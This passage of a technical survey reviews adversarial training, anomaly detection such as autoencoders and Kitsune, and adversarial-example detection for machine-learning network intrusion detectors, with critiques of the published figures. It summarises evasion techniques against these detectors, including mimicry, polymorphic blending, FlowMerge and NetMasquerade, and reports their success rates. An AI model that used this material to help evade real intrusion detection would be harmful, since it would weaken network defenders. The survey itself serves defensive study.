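The perturbation budget increases in equal steps over 20 epochs to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, so the network trains on weak perturbations before strong ones.

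The linear detector from the earlier example shows what one such step does to the decision boundary. FGSM turned its malicious flow into (0.40, 0.50, 0.70), which scored −0.2 and passed as benign. Suppose the defender trains on this altered flow alone, with the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for an attack, and a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient raises each weight by 0.275 times the feature's value, and the constant by 0.275. The new detector is

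score = −1.89 × duration + 1.14 × bytes + 3.19 × packet rate − 1.73

The altered flow now scores 0.32, so the detector raises an alert. The original flow's score has risen from 0.4 to 0.94, and the smallest budget that evades the detector has grown from 0.067 to 0.152. The boundary has moved away from the attack, into a region the detector used to classify as benign.

Some benign traffic also falls in that region. A benign flow with duration 0.40, bytes 0.50 and packet rate 0.65 scored −0.35 before the step and scores 0.16 after it, so it now causes a false alarm. In real training, the learning rate is far smaller and the batch also contains benign flows, which push the boundary back. But detecting altered attacks still conflicts with avoiding false alarms wherever those attacks and benign flows have similar features.

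The step also helped against an attack it did not include. An attacker who sends the same packets more slowly could evade the old detector by stretching the flow by 15%, and now has to stretch it by about 40%. The training example imitated that attack poorly, since it required more packets carrying fewer bytes, but it changed duration and packet rate in the same directions.

### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

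Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten steps add ten pairs of passes to the pair that updates the weights. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an average of 8 to 10 times the computation of normal training. Nasir and colleagues measured a smaller increase in training time, from 1.2 minutes per epoch to 2.8 with standard adversarial training and 3.3 with their own method. Their networks are tiny, so fixed overheads may account for much of the time. All three networks took 0.8 milliseconds per prediction, so the extra computation slows training but not detection.

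Realistic examples can take much longer to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for PGD to make one altered botnet example and 0.95 seconds for an attack that respects the constraints of network traffic. For Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that modifies the program and checks that it still runs took 45 seconds. At 45 seconds each, 100,000 examples would take 52 days on one machine.

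The loss of clean accuracy varies widely. Nasir and colleagues found no loss, with accuracy at 94.2% before adversarial training and 94.9% after. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured ROC AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious flow above a random benign one. On traffic from the Virut botnet, ROC AUC fell from 79.96% to 78.75% after training with PGD, but to 71.91% after training with the realistic attack. They had set PGD to stop as soon as an altered flow fooled the model, which keeps examples close to the model's decision boundary and limits the loss of clean performance.

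These averages give little information about the false-alarm rate at the threshold an operator would use. Even a small rise in that rate matters because almost all traffic is benign.

### An early test and a recent follow-up

Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested adversarial training on NSL-KDD. Their network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, separated attacks from normal traffic with 99.61% accuracy. White-box FGSM lowered this to 14.13%, and PGD and the basic iterative method (a repeated FGSM without random starts) lowered it to 8.85%. These figures include altered benign records as well as attacks. However, at 8.85% accuracy the network classified only about 2,230 of the 25,193 test records correctly, and 11,725 of the records were attacks, so at least 81% of the attacks passed as normal.

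Debicha and colleagues then mixed PGD examples into the training data, varying the training budget and the share of altered examples, which ranged from 30% to 90%. They plot the resulting accuracy but give no figures in the text. The trained detectors withstood PGD better, but accuracy still fell considerably once the attacker's budget was large enough. A larger training budget helped up to a point. The share of altered examples had no consistent effect, except at a training budget of 0.7, where higher shares helped. Apparently, once a network has seen enough altered examples, it gains little from more of the same kind. Accuracy on unaltered records fell slightly.

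Abou Khamis, Shafiq and Matrawy published a min-max defence for intrusion detectors in 2020, before the study that Debicha and colleagues believed was the first of its kind.

The closest recent follow-up, *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026), also used NSL-KDD, but with its official test file. Debicha and colleagues had split the training file at random, which makes the task much easier. Without adversarial training, the seven ordinary models that Soltani and colleagues tested on the official file reached recall of only 77% to 80% on unaltered records.

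The detector in this follow-up is a stack of seven models whose outputs feed an eighth, with an autoencoder that rechecks whatever the stack calls benign. Its adversarial examples come from FGSM and from a generative adversarial network. The generator rewrites only the features that an attacker could change and leaves the rest alone. A discriminator, helped by three conventional classifiers that vote with it, tries to tell the rewritten attacks from real benign traffic, and the generator learns from its failures. Adding these examples to the training data changed the detection rate as follows, apparently on unaltered traffic:

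| Detector | NSL-KDD before | NSL-KDD after | UNSW-NB15 before | UNSW-NB15 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack alone | 72.42% | 90.29% | 86.05% | 99.78% |
| Stack and autoencoder | 77.80% | 92.99% | 86.23% | 99.97% |

The improvement in detection rate is large, but that rate does not count false alarms. Soltani and colleagues also report an accuracy of 77.71% for the full system on unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic. If the system misses almost no attacks, nearly all of its errors must be false alarms. Benign flows make up about 45% of that test set, so the system would raise an alert on roughly half of them. As in the linear example, adding altered malicious flows without enough benign flows to balance them may have shifted the boundary so that more benign flows are classified as malicious. The autoencoder also adds false alarms, and the published figures do not separate the two causes.

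On traffic altered by the generative network, the full system detected 87.55% of attacks on NSL-KDD and 91.24% on UNSW-NB15. But a plain nearest-neighbour classifier with no adversarial training had a higher F1 than the full system in every condition on UNSW-NB15, including 81.99% against 79.84% on the altered traffic. Soltani and colleagues also describe training on one attack and testing on the other, which would test generalisation directly, but they report no separate results for it.

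### Variants for intrusion detection

Training on a single attack takes the least computation of any variant and is the easiest to overrate. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 95.3% accuracy on clean traffic and 94.5% on traffic altered with FGSM, after training with FGSM examples. According to a table by Nasir and colleagues, the model is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. FGSM needs a gradient, which such a model lacks, so the altered flows must have been generated using another model. The result shows that the trees can learn to recognise FGSM examples from one substitute model, but not how they would perform against an attack aimed at them directly.

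Multi-attack training mixes examples from several attack methods, as Soltani and colleagues did with FGSM and a generative network. The variety helps only if the methods alter flows in different ways. FGSM and PGD examples from one model are often very similar because both methods follow that model's gradient. Generative networks can produce more varied examples, but a network that keeps repeating one successful alteration adds little. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that training-based defences depend on the diversity, quality and realism of their examples.

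The term "ensemble adversarial training" has two meanings. Tramèr and colleagues introduced it for training one model on adversarial examples made against several others. This prepares the model for transfer attacks and stops it from lowering its training loss by making its own gradient useless to the attack. In intrusion detection, the term can also mean combining the decisions of several adversarially trained detectors. One such ensemble cut the average success rate of transfer attacks from 0.41 to 0.03 in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026).

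Decision trees need a different form of adversarial training. Suppose a tree separates attacks from benign flows at a packet rate of 0.75. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move any flow between 0.65 and 0.85 across that threshold. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the unmodified training flows. Robust tree training instead scores each candidate threshold as if every flow that could be moved across it ended up on the side that makes the separation worse. It therefore favours thresholds with few flows nearby, even if they separate the original data less well.

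Simple retraining on altered samples is another option, but it may restore only part of the recall lost to an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an experiment by Apruzzese and colleagues on CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic recordings. Random changes to flow duration, bytes and packets lowered a random forest's recall from 0.97 to 0.34. Retraining on flows altered in the same way raised it to only 0.60, while removing the three features before training gave a recall of 0.89.

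Some forests may not need hardening. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed addresses, ports, flow IDs and timestamps, then attacked an undefended random forest and an XGBoost model through 42 features that an attacker can influence. With a budget of 0.2, which lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, the forest would still catch at least 99.8% of the tested attack flows. This was confirmed by an exact search, which can prove that no evasion exists within the budget. The forest of Raj and colleagues had failed under far smaller changes, but those included changes to the timestamp and flow ID. Choosing features that an attacker can't change may therefore protect a forest more than adversarial training does, although the paper did not verify why its trees withstood the attack.

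### Layer-wise regularisation

Nasir and colleagues try to improve on standard adversarial training by looking inside the network. Their method, LARAR, measures how far the altered flows shift the output of each hidden layer:

LVS = average of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the layer's output for the original flow and h(x′) is its output for the altered one. A layer vulnerability score (LVS) of 0.12 means the alteration shifts the layer's output by 12% of its size. LARAR adds these scores to the loss, each multiplied by a weight that the network learns along with its other parameters. This is meant to penalise the more vulnerable layers more heavily. Three further terms train a small classifier on each hidden layer, keep the last layer's output stable under alteration, and bring the gradients for original and altered flows closer together.

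The test used the UNSW-NB15 dataset and a budget of 0.3, three times the largest that Raj and colleagues used in their experiment. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.2 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 94.9 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| LARAR | 95.0 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 |

LARAR does best in every column, but under attack it still does worse than a coin toss. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the four-point lead over standard training is due to chance. The PGD test is also weak. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, which is a third of the budget. This may be why both trained networks did better against PGD than against the single step of FGSM, even though a proper PGD search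 should be the harder test. The inner loop of the training used the same PGD settings.

The learned weights are a bigger problem. Each one starts at 1.0, and its gradient is always positive because a vulnerability score can't be negative. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weights at every step, and they end at −19.3 and −19.1. With negative weights, the penalty term rewards vulnerability, because higher scores lower the loss. By the paper's formula, the term contributes about −1.4 to the final loss. The layer with the higher score receives the more negative weight, which is the opposite of what Nasir and colleagues intended.

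The paper interprets the negative weights as stronger pressure on the vulnerable layers, but this doesn't follow from the formula. The scores did fall during training, from 0.156 to 0.125 in the first layer and from 0.172 to 0.114 in the second, but the term that stabilises the last layer could explain that. In a test of the components, the layer-wise term raised accuracy under PGD from 28.7% to 30.9%. The gain may be real, but the proposed mechanism can't explain it. Keeping the weights positive and fixed would be a simple test of the original idea.

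### Whether unrealistic examples protect against realistic attacks

Most adversarial training uses altered flows that no real traffic could produce, because these take little computation to generate. To test whether this matters, Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened a model with an unrealistic attack in each of three tasks, measured how well it withstood a realistic one, and compared it with a model hardened on realistic examples.

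The botnet task used CTU-13 recordings of the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets. Each detector was a neural network trained on some recordings and tested on others. Botnet traffic made up less than 1% of the data. The unrealistic attack, PGD, could change features independently, and none of its examples satisfied the known constraints on the features. The realistic attack, FENCE, groups features that depend on one another, such as packets and bytes, into families. It changes the feature with the largest gradient, then recalculates the rest of that feature's family to match. All of its examples satisfied the constraints, though the test altered features without sending any packets.

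Both kinds of training ran for ten epochs with five attack steps per example, and limited the total distance to 12 in scaled units. In the test, FENCE ran for 100 steps. It evaded the Neris detector every time before hardening, but never evaded any of the three detectors after they were trained with PGD.

For the text and malware tasks, the table shows the percentage of altered inputs that the model still classified correctly. For botnets, it shows the percentage of altered botnet flows that the model detected. The last column shows how similar the unrealistic and realistic attacks are in direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

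| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples | Similarity of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet: Neris | 0.00 | 100 | 100 | 0.88 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 | 0.97 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Text: film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 | 0.89 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 | 0.92 |
| Malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 | 0.39 |

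The text task used character swaps such as "pKorly" for "poorly" as the unrealistic attack and synonyms as the realistic one. Training on swaps gave some protection, but much less than training on synonyms. In the malware task, PGD examples were almost useless for training a random forest. Examples from a second attack, MoEvA2, were almost useless too, even though they satisfied every specified constraint, so satisfying constraints is not enough to make a training example useful.

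Adding more examples didn't help either. Using four times as many character swaps did not close the gap in the text task, and increasing the malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small batch of unrealistic examples brings no improvement, a larger one won't.

They give three conditions for hardening to carry over: the unrealistic examples must move inputs in the same direction as the realistic ones, about as far, and through the same features. The botnet results fit the conditions on direction and features. Both attacks made their largest changes to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which serves encrypted web traffic. Once training had corrected the model's weakness on that feature, FENCE had few other weaknesses to exploit.

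The condition on distance has weaker support. Dyrmishi and colleagues divide the size of each alteration by the distance from the original flow to the nearest benign one. On Neris, the average was 0.12 for PGD and 0.49 for FENCE. They call these values similar, although one is about four times the other. The contrast is much clearer in the malware task, where the values were 0.02 and 42.26.

Direction can't be the whole explanation, because the text attacks were about as closely aligned in direction as the botnet attacks, yet protection was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the partial protection to coverage. The synonym attack's examples were 6% to 104% more spread out than the character swaps, depending on the class of text, so the swaps missed many weak spots.

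There are reasons to be cautious about the perfect botnet scores. The Virut test set had about 5,000 flows, so if botnet traffic was as rare there as in the rest of the data, the 100% was computed from only a few dozen flows. The Rbot detector had a ROC AUC of only 63.5%, which would make it a poor detector even without an attacker. Both attacks also follow gradients, so a network whose gradient had become uninformative could defeat both without being robust. Testing with a realistic attack that needs no gradient would settle whether this happened.

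These conditions suggest a small check that an operator can run before committing to examples that take a lot of work to produce. The check needs a few dozen realistic attacks, made by altering real traffic and replaying it. If PGD examples move the features in roughly the same directions as these attacks, training on the PGD examples is worth trying. In the linear example, the similarity between the FGSM change and the timing change is 0.77, and one training step on the FGSM flow made the timing attack harder.

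### Whether it protects only against attacks seen in training

Adversarial training can protect against attacks that were not used in training, contrary to a common objection. PGD training stopped FENCE in the botnet task. In the text task, a model trained against one synonym attack withstood a different one just as well. For offensive tweets, accuracy under the second attack rose from 18.45% to 44.95%. In the experiment by Nasir and colleagues, PGD training raised accuracy under FGSM and transfer attacks, though from a very low base.

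But the objection holds for attacks that alter flows in a different way. Alatwi and Morisset describe FlowMerge, an attack by Abusnaina and colleagues that averages or adds together the features of a malicious flow and a typical flow from the class being imitated. Adversarial training improved a detector's resistance to standard attacks such as PGD, but not to FlowMerge. Averaging moves a flow halfway towards its target, which is probably much further than the training examples went. Adversarial training failed in the same way on the malware task. Its success depends on whether the training examples covered the direction and size of the change, which is hard to judge from the name of the attack algorithm.

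Detecting a new kind of intrusion is a different problem from detecting an altered version of a known attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* compared the two on CICIDS2017, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It measured how many altered flows from known attacks each detector caught, at perturbation budgets up to 0.2. It then left one attack family at a time out of the training data and measured how many flows from that family the retrained detector caught.

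| Detector | Altered known attacks caught | Unseen families caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The gap ranges from 24 to 72 percentage points. Every detector caught distributed floods without having trained on them, probably because the training data still contained ordinary floods. Password guessing was much harder to catch. XGBoost caught 4% of it and the convolutional network caught none. The results also varied with the random sample used for training. The transformer, a network that weighs each feature against the others, caught 88% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four.

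None of these four detectors was adversarially trained, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training would help or hurt detection of new attack families. But the results indicate that a high score against altered attacks, which papers on adversarial training usually report, is no evidence that a detector will recognise a new attack.

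## Anomaly detectors that learn normal traffic

The supervised detectors missed many new attack families because they had learned what attacks look like from a fixed set of examples. An anomaly detector learns from benign traffic alone, so it should still flag an attack that is new or has been altered to fool a classifier. However, an attack can resemble benign traffic, in which case the detector may miss it.

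### How an autoencoder scores a flow

Many of these detectors use an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce benign flows and then handles each new flow in four steps:

1. The encoder, the first half of the network, compresses the flow's features into a smaller set of numbers, the code.
2. The decoder, the second half, rebuilds all the features from the code.
3. The detector measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the rebuilt flow and the original.
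4. If the error is above a threshold, the detector raises an alert.

The usual measure is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² )

Here n is the number of features, xᵢ is a feature of the original flow and x̂ᵢ is the same feature after rebuilding.

The compression is essential because a network with a large enough code could copy any input perfectly, including attacks. A small code forces the network to rely on regularities in benign traffic, such as longer flows carrying more bytes, so it reconstructs a flow inaccurately when the flow breaks those regularities.

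A toy autoencoder can use the same three features as the linear detector. Suppose that on one network, normal flows have roughly equal scaled values for duration and bytes, and a packet rate near 0.40. The encoder stores one number, the average of duration and bytes. The decoder uses that number for both features and always fills in 0.40 for packet rate. (A real autoencoder would learn such rules from traffic.)

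| Flow | Duration, bytes, packet rate | Code | Rebuilt flow | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Attack | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Attack lasting a third longer | 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.14 |

The benign flow and the original attack have the same code, so the decoder produces the same output for both, but only the benign flow is close to that output. The slower attack, which easily evaded the linear detector, still has a reconstruction error almost three times that of the benign flow here.

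### Setting the threshold

Whether an error of 0.14 raises an alert depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. To set the threshold, the operator runs benign flows not used in training through the autoencoder and sorts their errors. Suppose there are 1,000 such flows, and the eleven largest errors are 0.31, 0.24, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11. If the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten of these flows can raise alerts, so the threshold is the eleventh-largest error, 0.11.

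| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Original attack (0.26) | Slower attack (0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | Caught | Caught |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | Caught | Missed |
| 0.1% | 0.24 | Caught | Missed |
| 0% | 0.31 | Missed | Missed |

In the last row, the threshold is the largest error seen in benign traffic, a rule some systems use. A single odd but harmless flow can then raise the threshold enough that both versions of the attack go undetected. The 0.1% row isn't much safer, because its threshold also depends on one or two unusual flows. Estimating a rate as low as 1 in 10,000, which an operator may well need, requires at least tens of thousands of benign flows.

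Researchers often accept far more false alarms than that. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* sets its autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on benign traffic, so the detector flags about one in twenty normal samples by design. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses the 99th percentile.

The false-alarm rate may also change after the threshold is set. When that second paper set thresholds on the earlier part of each recording and tested on the later part, the rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, even though the recordings covered only five days. The three models were supervised, but an anomaly detector's threshold has the same weakness.

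### One-class classifiers and isolation forests

A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the benign training flows and flags whatever falls outside it. The best-known version is the one-class support vector machine. Deep SVDD, a neural-network version, learns to map benign flows close to a central point and uses a new flow's distance from that point as its anomaly score.

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data on a randomly chosen feature and cut-off until each flow is isolated. An unusual flow tends to need fewer splits than a flow in a dense region of the data, so a low average number of splits indicates an anomaly.

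It's unclear which model is best. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) cites a comparison by Verkerken in which autoencoders beat one-class support vector machines, isolation forests and a simpler statistical method. In *INTACT* (2026), which trained its models on 1.6 million normal flows from a real network, the autoencoder came last, with a ROC AUC of 0.896 on validation data, against 0.978 for Deep SVDD and 0.973 for the isolation forest. The models only had to find connections that had exceeded a permitted lifetime, a much narrower task than finding intrusions.

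In the same experiment, a high ROC AUC did not guarantee a high F1 score. Deep SVDD and the isolation forest both had a ROC AUC of about 0.96 on the test data, but their F1 scores were only 0.50 and 0.41.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested the case for anomaly detection more directly. Besides its four supervised detectors, it trained an autoencoder and an isolation forest on benign flows alone, with the same 1% false-alarm target. Every attack family was new to these two models, so they should have done best on new families, where the supervised detectors were weakest. But they did not close the gap between catching altered versions of known attacks and catching new families. A detector that learns only normal traffic needs no attack examples, but at this false-alarm target it catches a new attack only if the attack looks more unusual than about 99% of benign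 flows.

### Kitsune

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector designed to run on cheap routers, learn from the local network's traffic, and work without labels or an expert to maintain it. Han and colleagues later attacked this detector with altered packets.

Kitsune scores packets rather than flows. For each packet, it computes 23 statistics over each of five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, giving 115 in total. These describe recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines, including packet sizes, counts and delays. Kitsune reduces the weight of older traffic without storing past packets by multiplying its running totals by 2^(−λt), where t is the time since the last update. λ sets the rate of decay, so with λ = 1 a packet's weight halves every second.

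The next stage groups features that tend to rise and fall together, with a limit on the size of each group. Each group has its own small autoencoder, which passes its reconstruction error to a final autoencoder that has learned which combinations of errors are normal. If two errors have always risen together and one now rises alone, the final score goes up even when neither error is unusual by itself.

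Splitting the work this way also saves computation. On one core of a Raspberry Pi, a single large autoencoder handled about 1,000 packets a second, while 35 small ones handled about 5,400. Kitsune trains on each packet once and then discards it.

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network of household devices and PCs, where they infected a camera with the Mirai botnet malware. The nine attacks also included scans, floods and a wiretap on a cable. The wiretap sent no attack packets past the sensor but changed the timing of ordinary ones. Each detector was supposed to learn from the first million packets of a recording and then score the rest, but the Mirai recording has only 764,137 packets.

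Kitsune outperformed two other detectors that learn packet by packet. On six of the nine attacks, it also had a lower equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common) than a Gaussian mixture model, which describes normal traffic as a set of overlapping clusters. The mixture model can go through the training data many times, which gives it an advantage over Kitsune. The paper shows detection rates only in charts, at thresholds that gave false-alarm rates of 0 or 0.1%.

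These results were strong for 2018, but the test was easy. Training lasted 8 to 52 minutes and testing at most 75, so normal traffic had little time to change. Finding a threshold that gives exactly 0.1% false alarms also requires knowing which test packets are benign, which an operator doesn't know. And 0.1% isn't especially low when every packet gets a score. In the recording of the network scan, the first million packets took 33 minutes, or about 500 a second. At that rate, Kitsune would produce about 30 false alerts a minute unless something grouped them.

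Kitsune also assumes that no attack is under way while it trains. An intruder who is already on the network becomes part of its idea of normal. Mirsky and colleagues suggest skipping any training packet that already looks anomalous, and running a signature-based detector alongside. (If the detector keeps learning after installation, an attacker can also shift its baseline gradually.)

### Imitating normal traffic

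An anomaly detector tests whether traffic is unusual and uses that as a sign of harm. In the toy example, the attacker can send the same malicious packets at half speed, which doubles the duration and halves the packet rate. The flow becomes (0.60, 0.60, 0.40), which the autoencoder reconstructs with zero error, so no threshold can catch it.

The idea is much older than autoencoder-based detectors. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the mimicry attack against detectors that watch programs on a single computer. Some of these detectors record which short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) a program normally makes. An attacker can put harmless calls between the harmful ones until every short sequence is one the detector has recorded. Wagner and Soto broke a published detector and gave a worked example of such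 an attack.

In 2006, Fogla and colleagues extended mimicry to network traffic with the polymorphic blending attack. They targeted PAYL, a detector that learned how often each byte value occurs in the contents of normal packets. The attacker observes some normal traffic, encodes the malicious contents so that common bytes replace rare ones, and adds padding until the frequencies match. The attack also worked against a version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes, which are harder to match.

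Liu and colleagues recently tested NetMasquerade, the system that learns from whether its probes get through, against six targets, including the autoencoder-based detector Kitsune. Averaged over twelve kinds of attack, 91.8% of the disguised malicious flows evaded Kitsune. (The figure in the paper's text is 99.1%, but the individual results in its table average 91.8%.) The rate was lowest for encrypted spam, at 75.2%, and highest for Mirai, at 99.7%.

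Random changes to packet timing, limited to the same number of modifications, succeeded only 11.7% of the time. Kitsune therefore resists random changes but is defeated by changes that make traffic look more normal. The test even favoured Kitsune in one respect, because Liu and colleagues set its threshold to maximise F1, which requires labelled attacks that an operator may not have.

The test may have favoured the attacker. NetMasquerade learned what benign traffic looks like from a public recording of an internet backbone link in June 2023. For the four botnets, the detectors' training data included traffic recorded on the same link in August, so the attacker and the detectors learned from unusually similar normal traffic. This similarity can't explain the whole result, since the success rate was also above 90% for most of the other attacks.

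Attackers can make traffic look normal more easily by changing numbers than by changing packets. The timing changes in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* lost nearly all their effect on the anomaly score in a capture file, because times there must be whole microseconds and always move forward. Separate checks for tampering may catch some altered traffic, but they can't catch a port scan that is only slowed down, because it contains nothing artificial.

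### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators made so little use of machine-learning anomaly detection after years of promising research. They argued that the method is poorly suited to the task. Machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to recognise attacks without examples of them.

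They gave several reasons why networks make this especially hard. Traffic varies so much, even within one network, that a burst that looks alarming may be ordinary. Errors also do more harm than in an online shop, where a bad recommendation hardly matters. Each false alarm takes an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage. Finally, a detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, a problem they called the semantic gap.

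Later work confirms that normal traffic varies. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, looked for subgroups within benign traffic, which most researchers treat as a single class, in NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. Different clustering methods divided the traffic in different ways. A model that has to accept all of this variety as normal needs loose limits, which make it more likely to miss attacks.

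The most successful approach has been to narrow the task, as Sommer and Paxson recommended. Surveillance cameras do much the same thing all day, and Mirsky and colleagues mention camera networks as places where clean training traffic is practical to obtain. The same design would work less well on a university network, where thousands of people install whatever software they like.

Researchers have mostly addressed the harm from detection errors by improving how they measure it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and treats ROC AUC as secondary, because ROC AUC averages over thresholds that no operator would use. This measures performance more accurately, but the detectors still produce false alarms.

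The mimicry results suggest that better models of normal traffic won't close the semantic gap. Even a perfect model would flag a newly installed camera and miss an attack that stayed within normal limits. Closing the gap requires information beyond traffic statistics, such as a list of planned network changes or the packets' effects on the machine that receives them.

### Moving a model to another network

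Normal traffic depends largely on the network, so an anomaly detector trained on one network may fail on another. Mirsky and colleagues avoid the problem by training each copy of Kitsune where it will run. *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019) likewise recommends tailoring each installation to its own point in the network.

*On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) trained models on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. Supervised models lost an average of 56.28% of their performance. Unsupervised models, which learn without attack labels, lost 28.33%, and none of them did well on every pair of datasets. The smaller loss is encouraging, but it doesn't show that unsupervised models perform better on a new network, because they may have started with lower scores.

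Papers from 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites an experiment by D'Hooge and colleagues in which unsupervised models also did substantially worse on unfamiliar datasets. Supervised models can do even worse. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was 95.08% accurate on the UNSW-NB15 dataset and 99.79% accurate on TON IoT, but less than 40% accurate when it was trained and tested on different datasets.

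False alarms are the most immediate problem when a detector is moved to a new network. *IDSMorph* (2026) compared several detectors on new networks and measured false-positive rates above 45.74%, even when the detectors had some labelled data from the new network to adapt to. On the network with a million flows a day, that rate would mean more than 450,000 false alerts a day. The paper attributes the high rates to fixed definitions of benign behaviour. The comparison isn't specific to models trained only on benign traffic, but those models depend most on such a definition.

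Part of the trouble comes from features that identify a network without describing its behaviour. *NetVAD* (2026) warns that unsupervised models can rely on IP addresses, ports and timestamps. A model that has learned which addresses are normal in one office will treat every address in another office as anomalous. Removing these fields before training is easy and gives a fairer test of transfer, but it doesn't remove differences in how the networks behave.

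A model may also keep ranking traffic well while its threshold stops working. *INTACT* multiplied the duration of every test flow to imitate a change in the network. Deep SVDD's ROC AUC stayed between 0.965 and 0.976, but its F1 fell from 0.50 to about 0.32. In such cases, the operator can keep the model and reset the threshold on local traffic. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), which covers networks that control electrical substations, advises operators to reset the threshold this way before putting a detector into service.

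A network whose normal behaviour is different needs a model trained on its own traffic, because resetting the threshold is not enough. Suppose the toy autoencoder moves to a network where a typical benign flow is (0.50, 0.50, 0.80). The decoder still outputs 0.40 for packet rate, so ordinary traffic now has an error of 0.23. A threshold just above that would stop most of the false alarms and still catch the original attack, whose error is 0.26. But it would miss the same attack if the flow lasted only 10% longer.

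## Detectors that look for altered inputs

An adversarial-example detector runs beside another model and flags inputs that look altered, whatever their class. The system then rejects those inputs or passes them to a person. The detector should not flag an unaltered port scan, although an anomaly detector should, because the scan departs from normal traffic. Unlike an anomaly detector, an adversarial-example detector therefore has to learn what unaltered attacks look like, or it will flag all of them.

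These detectors usually protect a supervised classifier, although *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* aims to protect an autoencoder. They all rely on altered inputs carrying some trace of the change. Researchers have looked for traces inside the classifier, in a flow's position among other flows, in how well a generative network can rebuild the flow, and in how uncertain the classifier is.

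### The classifier's activations

An activation is the number that a neuron in the classifier outputs for a given input. The classifier may label an altered attack "benign" even though the attack produces activations that ordinary benign flows do not. Pawlicki, Choras and Kozik proposed checking for such activations in *Defending network intrusion detection systems against adversarial evasion attacks* (2020). Pawlicki's doctoral thesis, *The Application of Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection* (2020), describes the experiment in detail.

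The check takes the activations of the classifier's 102 neurons, including its two outputs, and labels the flow altered or unaltered. To train it, Pawlicki took 1,397 attack flows from CICIDS2017 and altered each one separately with FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. He mixed the 5,588 results with as many unaltered flows. He then compared five models as the check on a separate part of the data, with 5,588 altered flows and 543,661 unaltered ones.

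| Model used as the check | Altered flows caught | Unaltered flows flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% | 9% | 11% |
| Nearest neighbour | 99% | 9% | 11% |
| Neural network | 91% | 15% | 6% |
| AdaBoost (a weighted vote of simple models) | 90% | 12% | 7% |
| Support vector machine | 79% | 7% | 11% |

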